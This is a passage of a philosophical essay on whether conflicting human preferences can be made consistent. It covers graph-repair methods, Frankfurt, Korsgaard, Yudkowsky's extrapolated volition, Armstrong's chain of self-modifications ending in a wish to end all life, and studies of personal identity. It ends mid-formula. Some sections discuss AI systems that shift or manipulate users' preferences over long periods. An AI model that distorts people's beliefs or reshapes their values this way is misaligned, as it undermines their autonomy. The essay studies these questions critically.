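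A bargain may give some motives almost nothing, and Ngo notes that a coalition can leave them with almost no power. A reader of his essay thought an agent might as well delete a motive that the others always outvote, since the agent's behaviour would stay the same. Deleting it is safe only while the agent's circumstances stay the same too. If Ana deleted her curiosity because comfort and duty always outvoted it, she might regret this when a new option appeared that made no difference to her comfort or duty.

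### Repairing a preference graph

The most exact method treats preferences as a graph, with a dot for each option and an arrow for each preference, pointing from the preferred option to the other. Ana's graph is a triangle whose arrows form a loop. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, compares ways of turning such graphs into consistent rankings. The title refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms require preferences to be complete and transitive and add two conditions on gambles. In a shorter summary, niplav (2023) says he chose these axioms for convenience and does not endorse them as an ideal.

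One method makes the fewest possible changes to the arrows. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes, removing one arrow and adding another. If Ana ignores how strong her preferences are, she can break the circle by reversing any one arrow, so three rankings are equally close, the same three that her adviser could produce. If she takes strength into account and deletes her weakest preference, which is for the useful life over the quiet one, only one ranking remains: quiet, adventurous, useful.

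A second method, HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed for ranking problems, gives each option a score. It chooses scores whose differences match the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible, measured by the sum of the squared errors. For Ana's three lives, with scores q, a and u, it minimises

(q − a − 3)² + (a − u − 2)² + (u − q − 1)².

Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the three to add up to 0. Each life's score is then the strength with which it beats the others, minus the strength with which they beat it, divided by 3:

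- quiet: (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- adventurous: (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3
- useful: (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

The quiet life comes first again, but adventure and usefulness now tie. Both results are consistent, but they differ on whether adventure is better than usefulness, so Ana can't use consistency to choose between the methods.

Ana's preferences around the circle add up to 6 instead of 0, and the two methods remove those 6 units from different places.

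| Preference | Original strength | Removed by deleting the weakest | Removed by least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet over adventurous | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Adventurous over useful | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Useful over quiet | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Deleting the weakest preference keeps the other two at full strength, which implies that Ana prefers quiet to usefulness by 5 units. She originally preferred usefulness by 1 unit, so this preference changes by 6. Least squares spreads the change evenly across all three preferences, because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones. If Ana measured the total change without squaring, the two repairs would be equally good. According to *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the right repair depends on how one chooses to measure distance.

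The least-squares method also measures how much of a set of preferences no ranking can capture. The squares of Ana's original preference strengths add up to 14, of which the consistent part of her preferences accounts for 2 and the circular part for 12, or about 86 per cent. Jiang and colleagues use this kind of calculation to tell whether data support a meaningful overall ranking, and Ana's preferences barely do. If she preferred adventure to usefulness by 2.1 units instead of 2, the tie between them would break, so a slight exaggeration of one motive could decide which ranks higher.

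Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2024) propose another rule, for combining votes. It treats votes that form a cycle as a tie and removes them. If each of Ana's preferences counts as one vote, the rule removes them all and she has no ranking. If the strength of each preference is its number of votes, removing one vote from each preference leaves 2, 1 and 0, which ranks quiet first, adventurous second and useful third.

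None of these calculations gives Ana a way to acquire the preferences in the repaired graph. She prefers the useful life to the quiet one out of both curiosity and duty, and deleting an arrow changes neither motive. She could reach the first ranking if she came to think that a quiet life would satisfy her curiosity better than a useful one. Two of her three motives would then favour the quiet life, and she would have a reason of her own for the change. Without some such reason, she would have a consistent ranking that she didn't endorse.

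### Two reasonable demands that conflict

People often have consistent preferences about part of a subject. Someone may rank fruits consistently against each other, and dairy products likewise, and have circular preferences only when comparing fruit with dairy. It seems reasonable that a repair should leave the consistent parts alone. Since several rankings may be equally good repairs, niplav asks only that each of the largest consistent parts survive in at least one of them. It also seems reasonable to want a fairly short list of rankings, meaning that their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options, such as its square or cube.

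No method can always meet both demands. Ana's circle contains three consistent parts, one for each pair of lives, and a single ranking can preserve at most two of them, so she needs at least two rankings to preserve all three. Suppose someone has k separate circles of three options, and prefers everything in the first circle to everything in the second, and so on. Each largest consistent part contains one pair from each circle, so there are 3^k of them. A single ranking preserves at most 2^k, so the list must contain at least (3/2)^k rankings. That is at least 58 rankings for 10 circles (30 options), and at least about 4 × 10^17 for 100 circles.

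This also means that no method can always both preserve the consistent parts and finish in a reasonable time, because writing the list would take too long. This is less serious than it sounds, because a person could describe the whole list in the example briefly by saying which pairs each circle allows. niplav suspects that some graphs have no such short description but has not found such a graph.

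The practical methods also lose some of the consistent parts. In random samples of graphs with seven options, a consistent part survived on average in about 93 per cent of the rankings returned by the fewest-changes method, and in about 83 per cent for least squares, even with ties counted as survival. These samples may not resemble human preferences, but a small example shows how the losses happen. Suppose Ana keeps her circle of preferences and also considers teaching. She prefers adventure to teaching and teaching to quiet, and cannot rank teaching against usefulness. Her preference for quiet over adventure is now part of two circles. Reversing it breaks both, so the fewest-changes method always reverses it, even though it may be her strongest preference.

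Preferences about gambles are even harder to make consistent. A person may prefer one prize to another at some probabilities and reverse the preference at others, as in Allais's puzzle, and a single arrow between the prizes can't represent this. The study found no workable way to repair such preferences, which include the conflicts that people in the experiments most often decided to keep.

### Stopping early

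Every way of fully repairing conflicting preferences loses something, so a person might reasonably stop before her preferences are complete. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues, with low confidence, that intelligent creatures are unlikely to end up maximising a single fixed utility function. On this view, values influence decisions in ways that depend on the situation. People value play and friendship for their own sake, although evolution presumably favoured both because they helped people survive and have children. This is better evidence that people have many values than that those values must remain dependent on the situation, since a single utility function can include many values.

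One reader of that essay suggested that agents tend to resolve the conflicts they notice between things they care about a lot. They still don't want to maximise one thing everywhere, because that would mean changing themselves in ways they now oppose. This fits the laboratory results fairly well, since most people who saw a pointless cycle in their choices removed it, and many left other conflicts alone.

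Tying values to situations can avoid a cycle. Ana might want to be useful on weekdays and quiet at weekends, which is no more inconsistent than wanting a coat only in winter. But anyone who controls the situation can then choose which of her values applies, as an employer can by phoning on Sunday morning and turning it into a working day. A person's conflicts may also be useful while she is still changing. If Ana gave up curiosity at twenty to get a consistent ranking, she would have less to draw on at forty, when she might know much more about all three lives.

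Leaving some options unranked is often the smallest change that makes preferences consistent. Ana can break the circle by dropping her preference for the useful life over the quiet one. This takes one change to her graph, whereas reversing the preference would take two. She would still pay the trader to move from usefulness to adventure and from adventure to quiet. If he then offered her the useful life, she could refuse it under the rule that protected the musician, because she ranks it below the adventurous life she has already given up. She would keep her two stronger preferences and stop paying after two swaps.

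## Whether reflection ends in values the person would endorse

Ana could remove a conflict from her preferences and still not approve of what is left. Defenders of the second position hold that careful reflection leads to both consistency and endorsement, so they have to explain what endorsement is and why reflection should produce it.

### Taking sides with a desire

Frankfurt held that his unwilling addict sides with the second-order desire to be free of the craving, so the craving is not fully his own. The obvious objection is that a second-order desire is only one more desire. The addict can ask whether he approves of his wish to be free of the craving, then whether he approves of that approval, and so on. If every desire needs the support of a higher one, the series never ends and no desire is ever finally supported. The philosopher Gary Watson added in 1975 that someone might be a wanton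 about his second-order desires, having them without caring which of them wins.

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no question remains about his higher-order desires. This looked rather like refusing to keep questioning. In 1987 he improved the argument by comparing the commitment to a decision to stop checking a sum. Suppose a woman adds up a column of figures and gets 412, then adds it in another order and gets 412 again. She could keep checking forever, but she stops because she expects every further check to give the same result. She may be wrong, but she has a reason to stop. A person can likewise stop questioning a desire when he expects that more questions would not change his answer.

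Frankfurt later decided that no act of commitment is necessary. A person is wholehearted if he has examined his desires, understood them, and has no urge to change which of them he sides with. This ends the regress, because lacking an urge is not a further desire that needs approval. Having examined his desires also separates him from the wanton, who lacks the urge only because he has never looked. A person can be wholehearted without peace of mind. A recovering addict, for example, may feel the craving every day and still have no doubt that he wants to resist it.

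The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect. Repeated checks of a sum are evidence of its right answer, but a person's confidence that he would go on approving of a desire is evidence only about himself. A woman who grew up expecting very little may look honestly at her modest wishes and feel no urge to change them. Her wholeheartedness doesn't show that those wishes are the best ones for her.

### Becoming one agent

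The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that reflection should push people towards unity. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Suppose Ana wants to leave a dull dinner early. Once she asks whether her boredom is a reason to leave, how strongly she wants to leave doesn't settle the question. She needs a principle, and Korsgaard thinks she will find it in a description of herself that she values, such as friend, teacher or daughter. The principle must also apply to similar cases. If Ana treated boredom as a reason only tonight, nothing would distinguish her decision from acting on her strongest urge.

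Ana needs this unity because she has only one body and one life in which to act on all her motives. Korsgaard compares a person to a city with a constitution. The citizens disagree, but a procedure turns their proposals into something the city does, and those who lose still accept the result as their city's act.

This explains why someone with conflicting motives would want a way to settle them other than letting the strongest win, but it doesn't show that the settlement will be free of cycles. Ana's rule of following a majority of her motives was a constitution of sorts, and it produced her cycle. Unity also doesn't make a person good. G. A. Cohen replied to Korsgaard with the example of a mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and holds himself to it even when he would rather not. Korsgaard argues that such a code would not survive full reflection, because the man would see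 that valuing anything requires him to value humanity, in himself and in others. This claim is much more disputed than the claim about unity.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

If reflection did produce values that a person endorsed, there would be some reason to expect them to last. In a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows he would be content after taking it, but he refuses because he judges the pill by his current values, which oppose killing. An agent that can foresee the results of a change in its values will usually resist the change, even if its later self would be grateful for it.

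Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point about what is right. It holds that what is right for a person depends on where good reflection would take the mind he has now. Someone might reason that there is no harm in taking a pill that would make him commit murder, because it would also make murder all right. He would be mistaken, because the pill would only give him a new mind that wanted something else, just as a pill that changed how many apples he believed were on a table would not change how many were there.

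The Gandhi argument applies only to values that a person already endorses. An unwilling addict would gladly take a pill that ended his craving. The argument also assumes that a person's present values determine whether to accept the change, and Ana's don't. Suppose a pill would make her want the quiet life above all, and then live it. She prefers quiet to adventure but usefulness to quiet, so she should take the pill if she would otherwise have lived adventurously and refuse it if she would otherwise have lived usefully. The argument can explain why consistent values don't change, but it helps much less in explaining how an inconsistent person would arrive at them.

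Even Gandhi could lose his values in small steps. In a variation by Scott Alexander, someone offers him a million dollars to take a weaker pill, which reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He could do a great deal of good with the money, and he would still be very reluctant to murder. But he would then be slightly less reluctant when he considered the next pill. If each pill removes 1 per cent of his remaining reluctance, 69 pills will halve it. He can protect himself by setting a limit before he starts and giving himself a strong reason to keep to it, perhaps by leaving something precious with a friend who will destroy it if he goes past the limit.

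### Extrapolated volition

The most detailed account of where reflection might lead comes from a proposal for AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what humankind would want under better conditions. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B.

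1. We knew more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. We thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
3. We were more the people we wished we were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
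4. We had grown up farther together. People change in one another's company, so a prediction should not treat each person as if they were thinking alone in a padded cell.
5. The extrapolation converges. Where the outcome depends on choices that people have not yet made, the system should leave their options open.
6. Our wishes cohere. This is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.
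7. We would wish the extrapolation to work this way. It should draw only on the desires that a person would want it to include.
8. We would wish this interpretation of the result. The procedure can rewrite or even replace itself if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky doesn't promise that the result will be consistent. He uses "muddle" for cases where a person would still contradict herself, for instance by rejecting a banana if she got one and complaining if she didn't. "Spread" means unpredictability, and "distance" means how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If muddle and spread are too great, the system should stop or ask for help instead of guessing.

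What an extrapolated self may ask for also depends on how far it is from the present person. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He is stricter about what humans may do to one another, and thinks that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people are too fond of running one another's lives.

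The conditions about knowledge and thinking mostly help a person get what she already wants, while the condition about becoming who she wishes she were changes what she wants. Arbital describes the latter as greater self-knowledge with somewhat greater self-control, and acknowledges that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others.

### Seven small steps

Stuart Armstrong distrusts extrapolating his own values as much as anyone else's. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), he imagines a series of versions of himself, each of whom makes a change to his values that he considers an improvement.

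| Version | What he does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to value other people more |
| 2 | Makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and cares more about animals |
| 3 | Wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends equal concern to all sentient creatures |
| 4 | Finds sentience too vague a boundary, and extends his concern to all living things |
| 5 | Finds life vague as well, because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty |
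| 6 | Thinks that anything is beautiful to the right observer, and makes himself value everything |
| 7 | Sees that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and decides to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis |

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He would trust the person he wants to be to act well, but not to want to become the right person in turn, especially after several rounds of change. If someone told him that his own wishes led to this outcome, he would take it as a reason to change course. He thinks torture could also lead him from his present values to any others, so the last version's values get no authority from having grown out of his.

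Suppose each version of a person will accept a change of up to 10 points on some scale of values, and each change is exactly 10 points in the same direction. Every version approves of the next, but the seventh is 60 points away from the first. Similarly, the coffee drinker could not taste the difference between neighbouring cups but clearly preferred the first cup to the last.

Armstrong's readers raised several objections to his steps. One thought the first step was a mistake because "more altruistic" is too vague a direction to preserve anyone's values. Another objected only to the last step, since the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. A third pointed out that deciding to value everything worthwhile is circular, and that greater intelligence should make Armstrong more likely to notice this. A blurred boundary also doesn't imply that there is no difference between the two sides.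 Someone can care a lot about chimpanzees, a little about ants and not at all about viruses without knowing exactly where sentience begins.

These are good objections to this chain, but they don show how to prevent others. Yudkowsky, replying under the essay, imagined showing the chain to a young AI system as an example of what to avoid. The system asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule that forbids it. Readers could not agree even on the step. One suggested asking the system to make him a little smarter so that he could answer, but it would then ask him for a rule to determine which ways of making him smarter were safe.

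A more serious objection is that the first Armstrong may be in no position to judge the seventh. Another reader compared the first Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who opposed rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man would have been right about where the reasoning led and wrong to reject it for that reason. A conclusion can look absurd to someone who has not yet followed the arguments for it. This objection is strong for steps that rest on new facts or good arguments. But the chain starts with only a wish to care more, and no version learns much about the world along the way. A person has far less reason to defer to a later self who knows nothing that she doesn't and only wants something different.

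### Stable but not good

The seventh Armstrong might not want to change any further. He would then pass the test that tells a person seeking reflective equilibrium when to stop. Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that this test ignores the moral intuitions the person started from, so terrible values can pass it too.

Mistakes make the danger worse, because they are more likely to end the process early than to prolong it. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile her belief in preserving human cultures with her belief in individual freedom. Dropping one of them would make this much easier. If she does so by mistake, she probably won't readopt it, because once she has stopped caring about freedom, for example, she has lost her main reason to reconsider it. Someone who gets a sum wrong, by contrast, still wants the right answer and so has a reason to recheck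 it.

Small risks of losing a value add up over a long reflection. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of losing a given value at each step, and never recovers it, the chance that she still has it after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. After 300 steps it is about 5 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is invented, but long reflection is dangerous at any such rate unless she can recover the values she loses.

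Armstrong lists several kinds of remedy: making fewer errors, specifying the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise and avoid bad endings. One possible warning sign of a bad ending is simplicity. A reader proposed that resolving a conflict should never make a person's morality less complex, and Armstrong had suggested something similar. But another reader noted that someone with one set of moral rules for his own race and another for everybody else would simplify his morality by giving up the distinction, which a ban on simplification would prevent.

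The number of possible endings also matters. In the discussion of his earlier essay, Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points that lead to only a thousand endings. An average of ten billion starting points would lead to each ending, which suggests that the process determines the result far more than the person's original values do. One reader answered that such convergence might be a sign of objective morality, and another that many good procedures have few acceptable results. It would be hard to tell whether a single ending was a discovery or a flaw in the method, but if there are a thousand incompatible endings, it is hard to believe that everyone is discovering the same moral truth.

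Reflection may also have no end point. People have always adjusted their values to the societies they live in, and those societies keep changing. A reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* suggested that people should therefore ask what kind of change they want, instead of what final state it should reach.

### Too many ideal selves

Besides leading a person to bad values, reflection may lead her to any of several different sets of values, with no reason to prefer one over the others. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 against the view that what is good for someone is what she would want if she knew all about every life open to her. She would need to know what each life is like from the inside. If she tried them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, and recovered all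 the memories at the end, she would still have to combine experiences that do not fit together. An Amish woman's experience of her life may depend partly on not knowing the alternatives, and nobody can fully appreciate that life while remembering all the others.

A less exotic example from the philosophical literature is a woman who cares about health, friendship and interesting work, and above all about protecting nature. With perfect information and reasoning, she might become a conservationist on a remote island, a climate scientist in New York, a banker who invests in green technology, or a violent saboteur. Each of these selves is consistent and approves of her own life, but the saboteur horrifies the conservationist and despises her.

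She could listen to the ideal self most like her present one. But there are many ways to measure likeness, and she was consulting ideal selves because she doubted her present judgement. She could let them vote, but that raises the same problems Ana had with her three motives, and she might not want to follow the result. Or she could review all the candidates and appoint one as a kind of trustee for her life. That leaves the final decision to the least informed person involved, though at least every candidate has reasoned well.

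Carlsmith thinks the problem is deeper, because people have to decide what counts as reasoning well. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false, and an altruist knows it would convert her too. It is unclear whether her ideal self should have read it, since she would call it brainwashing beforehand but say afterwards that it had opened her eyes. Even requiring the ideal self to know more, which seems harmless, involves such choices. A reader of Armstrong's essay observed that a hundred heartwarming stories might make her care more about other people, while a hundred stories of cruelty might make her care less.

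Carlsmith considers three ways to settle what good reflection is. The facts alone are not enough, since knowing all of them would not tell a person how much weight to give simplicity against intuition, or whether to trust herself more when calm than when angry. She could use her present preferences about how to reflect, but these may conflict as badly as her other preferences, and it isn't clear why they should override them. Or she could use whatever procedure her ideal self would choose. But she has no ideal self until she has settled on a procedure, and approving of a procedure afterwards would not show that it was good, since a brainwashed person may approve of brainwashing.

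Adding more checks doesn't help. If ten copies of Ana thought about every step for a thousand years, she could still ask why there weren't a hundred, and who was checking the ten. This is Frankfurt's regress on a larger scale. The woman with the column of figures had good reason to expect that more checks would give the same sum, but Ana has no similar reason to expect that more checks would leave her values unchanged.

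Carlsmith concludes that an ideal self can advise a person but cannot decide for her who she should be. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the parts of himself that led to it. But almost none of a person's plausible ideal selves would want to spend life eating bricks, and he thinks their advice is worth having when they agree that widely. Where they disagree, the person has to create part of the answer. Another of Armstrong's readers took a related point from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that if someone cares about making such a choice freely herself, nobody can make it for her by predicting the result.

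This weakens the second position but does not refute it. A person may still reach consistent preferences she endorses, but she will get there partly by deciding who to become. Someone else who starts with the same values and reflects equally well might decide differently.

### Letting earlier selves approve each step

The most natural protection against a chain like Armstrong's is to let the earlier self approve each change before it happens. One reader of *Mahatma Armstrong* suggested that the second Armstrong should plead his case to the first, and that the third should appear only if the first accepts. The original person has to judge every change. Approval by the immediate predecessor would not be enough, since every version in the chain already has that.

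Armstrong also has to see far enough ahead. In a stricter version of the proposal, he considers everything that a change would eventually lead to, and refuses the first step if he dislikes the final result. This would stop him from destroying all life. But the reader who described this version admitted that a profound racist would then never accept a less racist version of himself, even if more facts and fewer biases would produce one. Such a veto might also keep children from ever growing up. Another reader compared the situation to children who foresee that they will come to care more about work and less about play, and who set out to solve this as a problem.

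The original self could instead argue with the final one and agree to the change only if persuaded. But the seventh Armstrong might regard hypnosis as a decent way to communicate with slower minds. To exclude such methods, someone has to decide what counts as fair persuasion and which facts each side should hear, which are much the same questions the extrapolation was supposed to answer.

Another remedy, from the reader who worried about the racist, is to allow only two or three steps. People could then improve a little without ending up somewhere horrifying. With a limit of two steps, Armstrong would remain devoted to humanity and become kinder to animals, which is not alarming. But limiting the number of steps does little unless their size is also limited, because one large change can have the same effect as six small ones. The limit would also stop a good process, not just a bad one. The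 reader would let people raise the limit later if their improved selves approved, but each increase would then be another step in the chain of changes.

A third reader proposed changing less at each stage. As he understood it, extrapolation changes a person's lower desires to match her higher ones, whereas reflective equilibrium adjusts both until they agree. Suppose a man smokes 20 cigarettes a day and wishes he wanted none. If only the lower desire changes, it changes by 20. If both change equally, each changes by 10. The total change is 20 either way, but the least-squares measure used to repair Ana's preferences falls from 400 to 200. The man ends up smoking 10 a day and thinking that is about right. He endorses his desires, which now agree, but his addiction has halved his wish to be free of it.

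### When to ask

All these remedies require someone to decide which of a person's selves gets to judge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that AI systems which influence people over long periods should meet several conditions, one of which is reflective endorsement. They write it as

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

τ is the whole course of events, including the changes in the person's preferences, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D measures how strongly she would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. Kanwal and Tran use her preferences at the end because people often come to regret things that pleased them at the time and to be glad of things that were hard.

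Suppose Ana can stay as she is or go through a long period of reflection that would change her values. The scores show how good each option looks by her current preferences and by the preferences she would have after changing.

| Preferences used to judge | Staying as she is | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's at the start | 8 | 3 |
| Ana's after changing | 2 | 9 |

If Ana changes, her final self prefers having changed, by 9 to 2. If she stays the same, her final self is her present self, who prefers having stayed the same, by 8 to 3. Both choices pass the test with no dissatisfaction, so the test can't settle which she should make. Giving her earlier self a veto would rule out the change, while averaging the two selves' scores would slightly favour it, by 6 to 5.

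Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran want limits on manipulation and on how far an AI system may distort people's beliefs. These limits would exclude some of the ways a system could produce a grateful final self, but two honest courses of reflection could still each end with the person approving of the result. Kanwal and Tran report that Micah Carroll and colleagues found the same dependence on timing in existing methods for training AI systems. Methods that learn from a person's demonstrations favour her early preferences, those that learn from her later ratings favour the preferences she has after using the system, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages her at the moment.

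Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that doesn't require choosing which moment's preferences count. It allows an action only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Ana's change fails because her present self scores it 3 and scores doing nothing 8. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often lead to inaction. The racist could keep his views under this rule as well.

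## Whether a consistent person would still be recognisably human

Suppose Ana has reflected for years, her preferences are no longer circular, and she approves of the person she has become. Her friends might still feel that something about her is no longer quite human, or no longer quite Ana. There are at least four ways to judge this, and whether her friends are right depends on which one they use.

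### Four tests

One test is whether a mind has enough of the psychological traits that nearly everyone shares, such as fear, grief, laughter, boredom and attachment to particular people. The test works badly for unusual people. A few people have never felt pain, and some with rare brain damage hardly feel fear, but nobody doubts that they are human. The test also works badly for people raised differently. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about improving human minds, points out that raising a generation without war would change every value that the experience of war has shaped, but those children would be as human as their grandparents.

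Anyone who uses this test also has to decide whether inconsistency belongs on the list of human traits. If it does, a consistent Ana fails by definition. The main reason to include it is weak. Everyone we know of is inconsistent, but every adult has also got a sum wrong, and someone who never did so again would still be human.

Another test is moral character. Ana fails it if she loses her conscience, or if her moral values change so much that people who relied on her no longer can. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) begins with Phineas Gage, a responsible and mild-mannered man who became impulsive and foul-tempered after an iron rod shot through his skull in 1848. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". They did not say he was no longer human, so this tests whether someone is still the same person. It works poorly for people who reform. A burglar who becomes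 honest has greatly changed his moral character, but his family may say he is finally himself.

Ana's family and friends could also be the judges, and she would fail if she seemed like a stranger to them. This test doesn't work for a hermit or for someone who has outlived everyone she knew. The judges can also be wrong. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and some parents disown a child who leaves their religion.

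The remaining test is whether Ana changed through an unbroken series of small steps rather than a sudden break. But sudden breaks happen in ordinary lives, when someone has a stroke or a religious conversion, and small changes can lead almost anywhere, as they did for Armstrong's seven versions of himself. As a safeguard, a reader's comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that someone improving their own mind should add or replace small parts one at a time, and keep an earlier version that can examine the result and undo it. This works best if the new version is honest with the old one, and it has the problems of any arrangement that gives the earlier self a veto.

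The tests often disagree about the same person.

| Case | Shared psychology | Moral character | Relationships | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana after the accident, with another woman's memories, attachments and tastes | Passes | Depends on the other woman | Fails | Fails |
| Ana after a thousand years, with no fears, favourites or doubts | Fails | May pass | Fails | Passes |
| A burglar who reforms overnight | Passes | Fails | May pass | Fails |
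| The seventh Armstrong, who wants to end all life | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Much of the disagreement arises because shared psychology is a test of whether someone is human, while the other three mostly test whether someone is still the same person.

### What people treat as the core of a person

Strohminger and Nichols ran five online studies with Americans on which changes lead people to say that someone is no longer the same. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. Some read that his mind was unchanged, and others that he had lost one capacity. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they disagreed that the patient was still Jim, with 4 as neutral.

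The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he had lost all his memories and when he had lost all his desires. Only the loss of his conscience took the average past neutral, to 4.8.

Two of the other studies used a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years, and rated how much each change had altered the friend's true self.

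| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

Scores varied a lot between kinds of memory. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 22. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter mainly because they connect people to one another.

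The last two studies asked about souls. When 318 people imagined a soul moving to a new body, they thought moral traits were the most likely to go with it. When 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they picked honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it, and a sense of humour in 23 per cent of the pairs that included that. People who didn't believe in souls or reincarnation gave similar answers to those who did.

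If these results apply to Ana, she could drop many of her preferences without seeming like a different person. In the study of pills, wanting to be a doctor scored only 36 and enjoying rock music scored 29. Of her three motives, she should be most careful about changing duty.

Improvements count as changes too. Removing psychopathy scored 74, one of the highest figures in that study. A friend who had become more honest in old age scored 61, compared with 71 for one who had become cruel. So if reflection made Ana much more generous, her friends might find her greatly changed. They might mind less if they agreed with her. Earlier research that Strohminger and Nichols cite found that people's own moral beliefs affect whether they attribute a moral change to someone's true self.

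Imagined pills and transplants are strange, and people may not know how they would react to real ones. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, therefore surveyed 248 people whose relatives or friends had one of three diseases. Most were the patient's spouse or partner, and 79 per cent dealt with the patient every day. The diseases were amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects control of the muscles; Alzheimer's disease, which typically causes memory loss; and frontotemporal dementia, which can damage honesty, empathy and restraint.

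| Average rating | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so the differences in the first two rows do not simply reflect how ill the patients were.

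The families also rated changes in 15 moral traits, such as loyalty, and 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as curiosity. Strohminger and Nichols estimated how much each kind of change contributed after accounting for the others. On a scale where 1 would be a very strong link, moral change scored 0.73 and loss of language 0.15. Memory loss and changes in the other traits made no detectable difference.

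Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The memory estimate could have been due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and how much of a stranger the patient had become, so a general feeling of loss could have influenced both answers.

Families who saw more moral change also said their relationship with the patient had deteriorated more. Their sense that the patient was a different person statistically accounted for nearly all of this link. This suggests that the tests of moral character and relationships will often agree in practice, though a single survey can't establish which change came first.

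None of this measures whether someone really is the same person. Starmans and Bloom (2018) object in *Nothing Personal* that many such experiments fail to separate similarity from identity. A woman may say her husband is not the man she married and still know which patient he is. The philosopher Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin reports in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021) that Nichols himself now thinks the findings concern what a person is like, not necessarily which person he is.

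Psychologists also disagree about why moral traits matter so much. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* proposes that how much we think a trait defines a person depends on how we think that person's traits cause one another. One person who read about Jim reasoned this way, saying that a man who forgot everything he had learned would have a different character and so be a different person. But 61 per cent of those who read that Jim had lost his conscience said that morality itself gives a person his identity, while only 34 per cent of those who read that he had lost his memories said the same of memory.

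The studies give only indirect evidence about a consistent Ana. Participants were never asked about a friend who had stopped contradicting herself, and they judged whether someone was the same person, not whether he was human.

### What consistency might cost

The mathematician Olle Häggström has suggested that human values may not become coherent unless people give up a central one. His example is a machine that would give people far more pleasure than ordinary life. Many people would refuse to spend their lives connected to it, even though the idea that a life goes well only if it feels good is appealing. If Ana believes that only pleasure matters but refuses the machine, she has to give up either the belief or the refusal to be consistent.

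She might be able to keep both values, however, by giving up only the claim that nothing except pleasure matters. Suppose she scores each life as

10p/(p + 1) + 8r,

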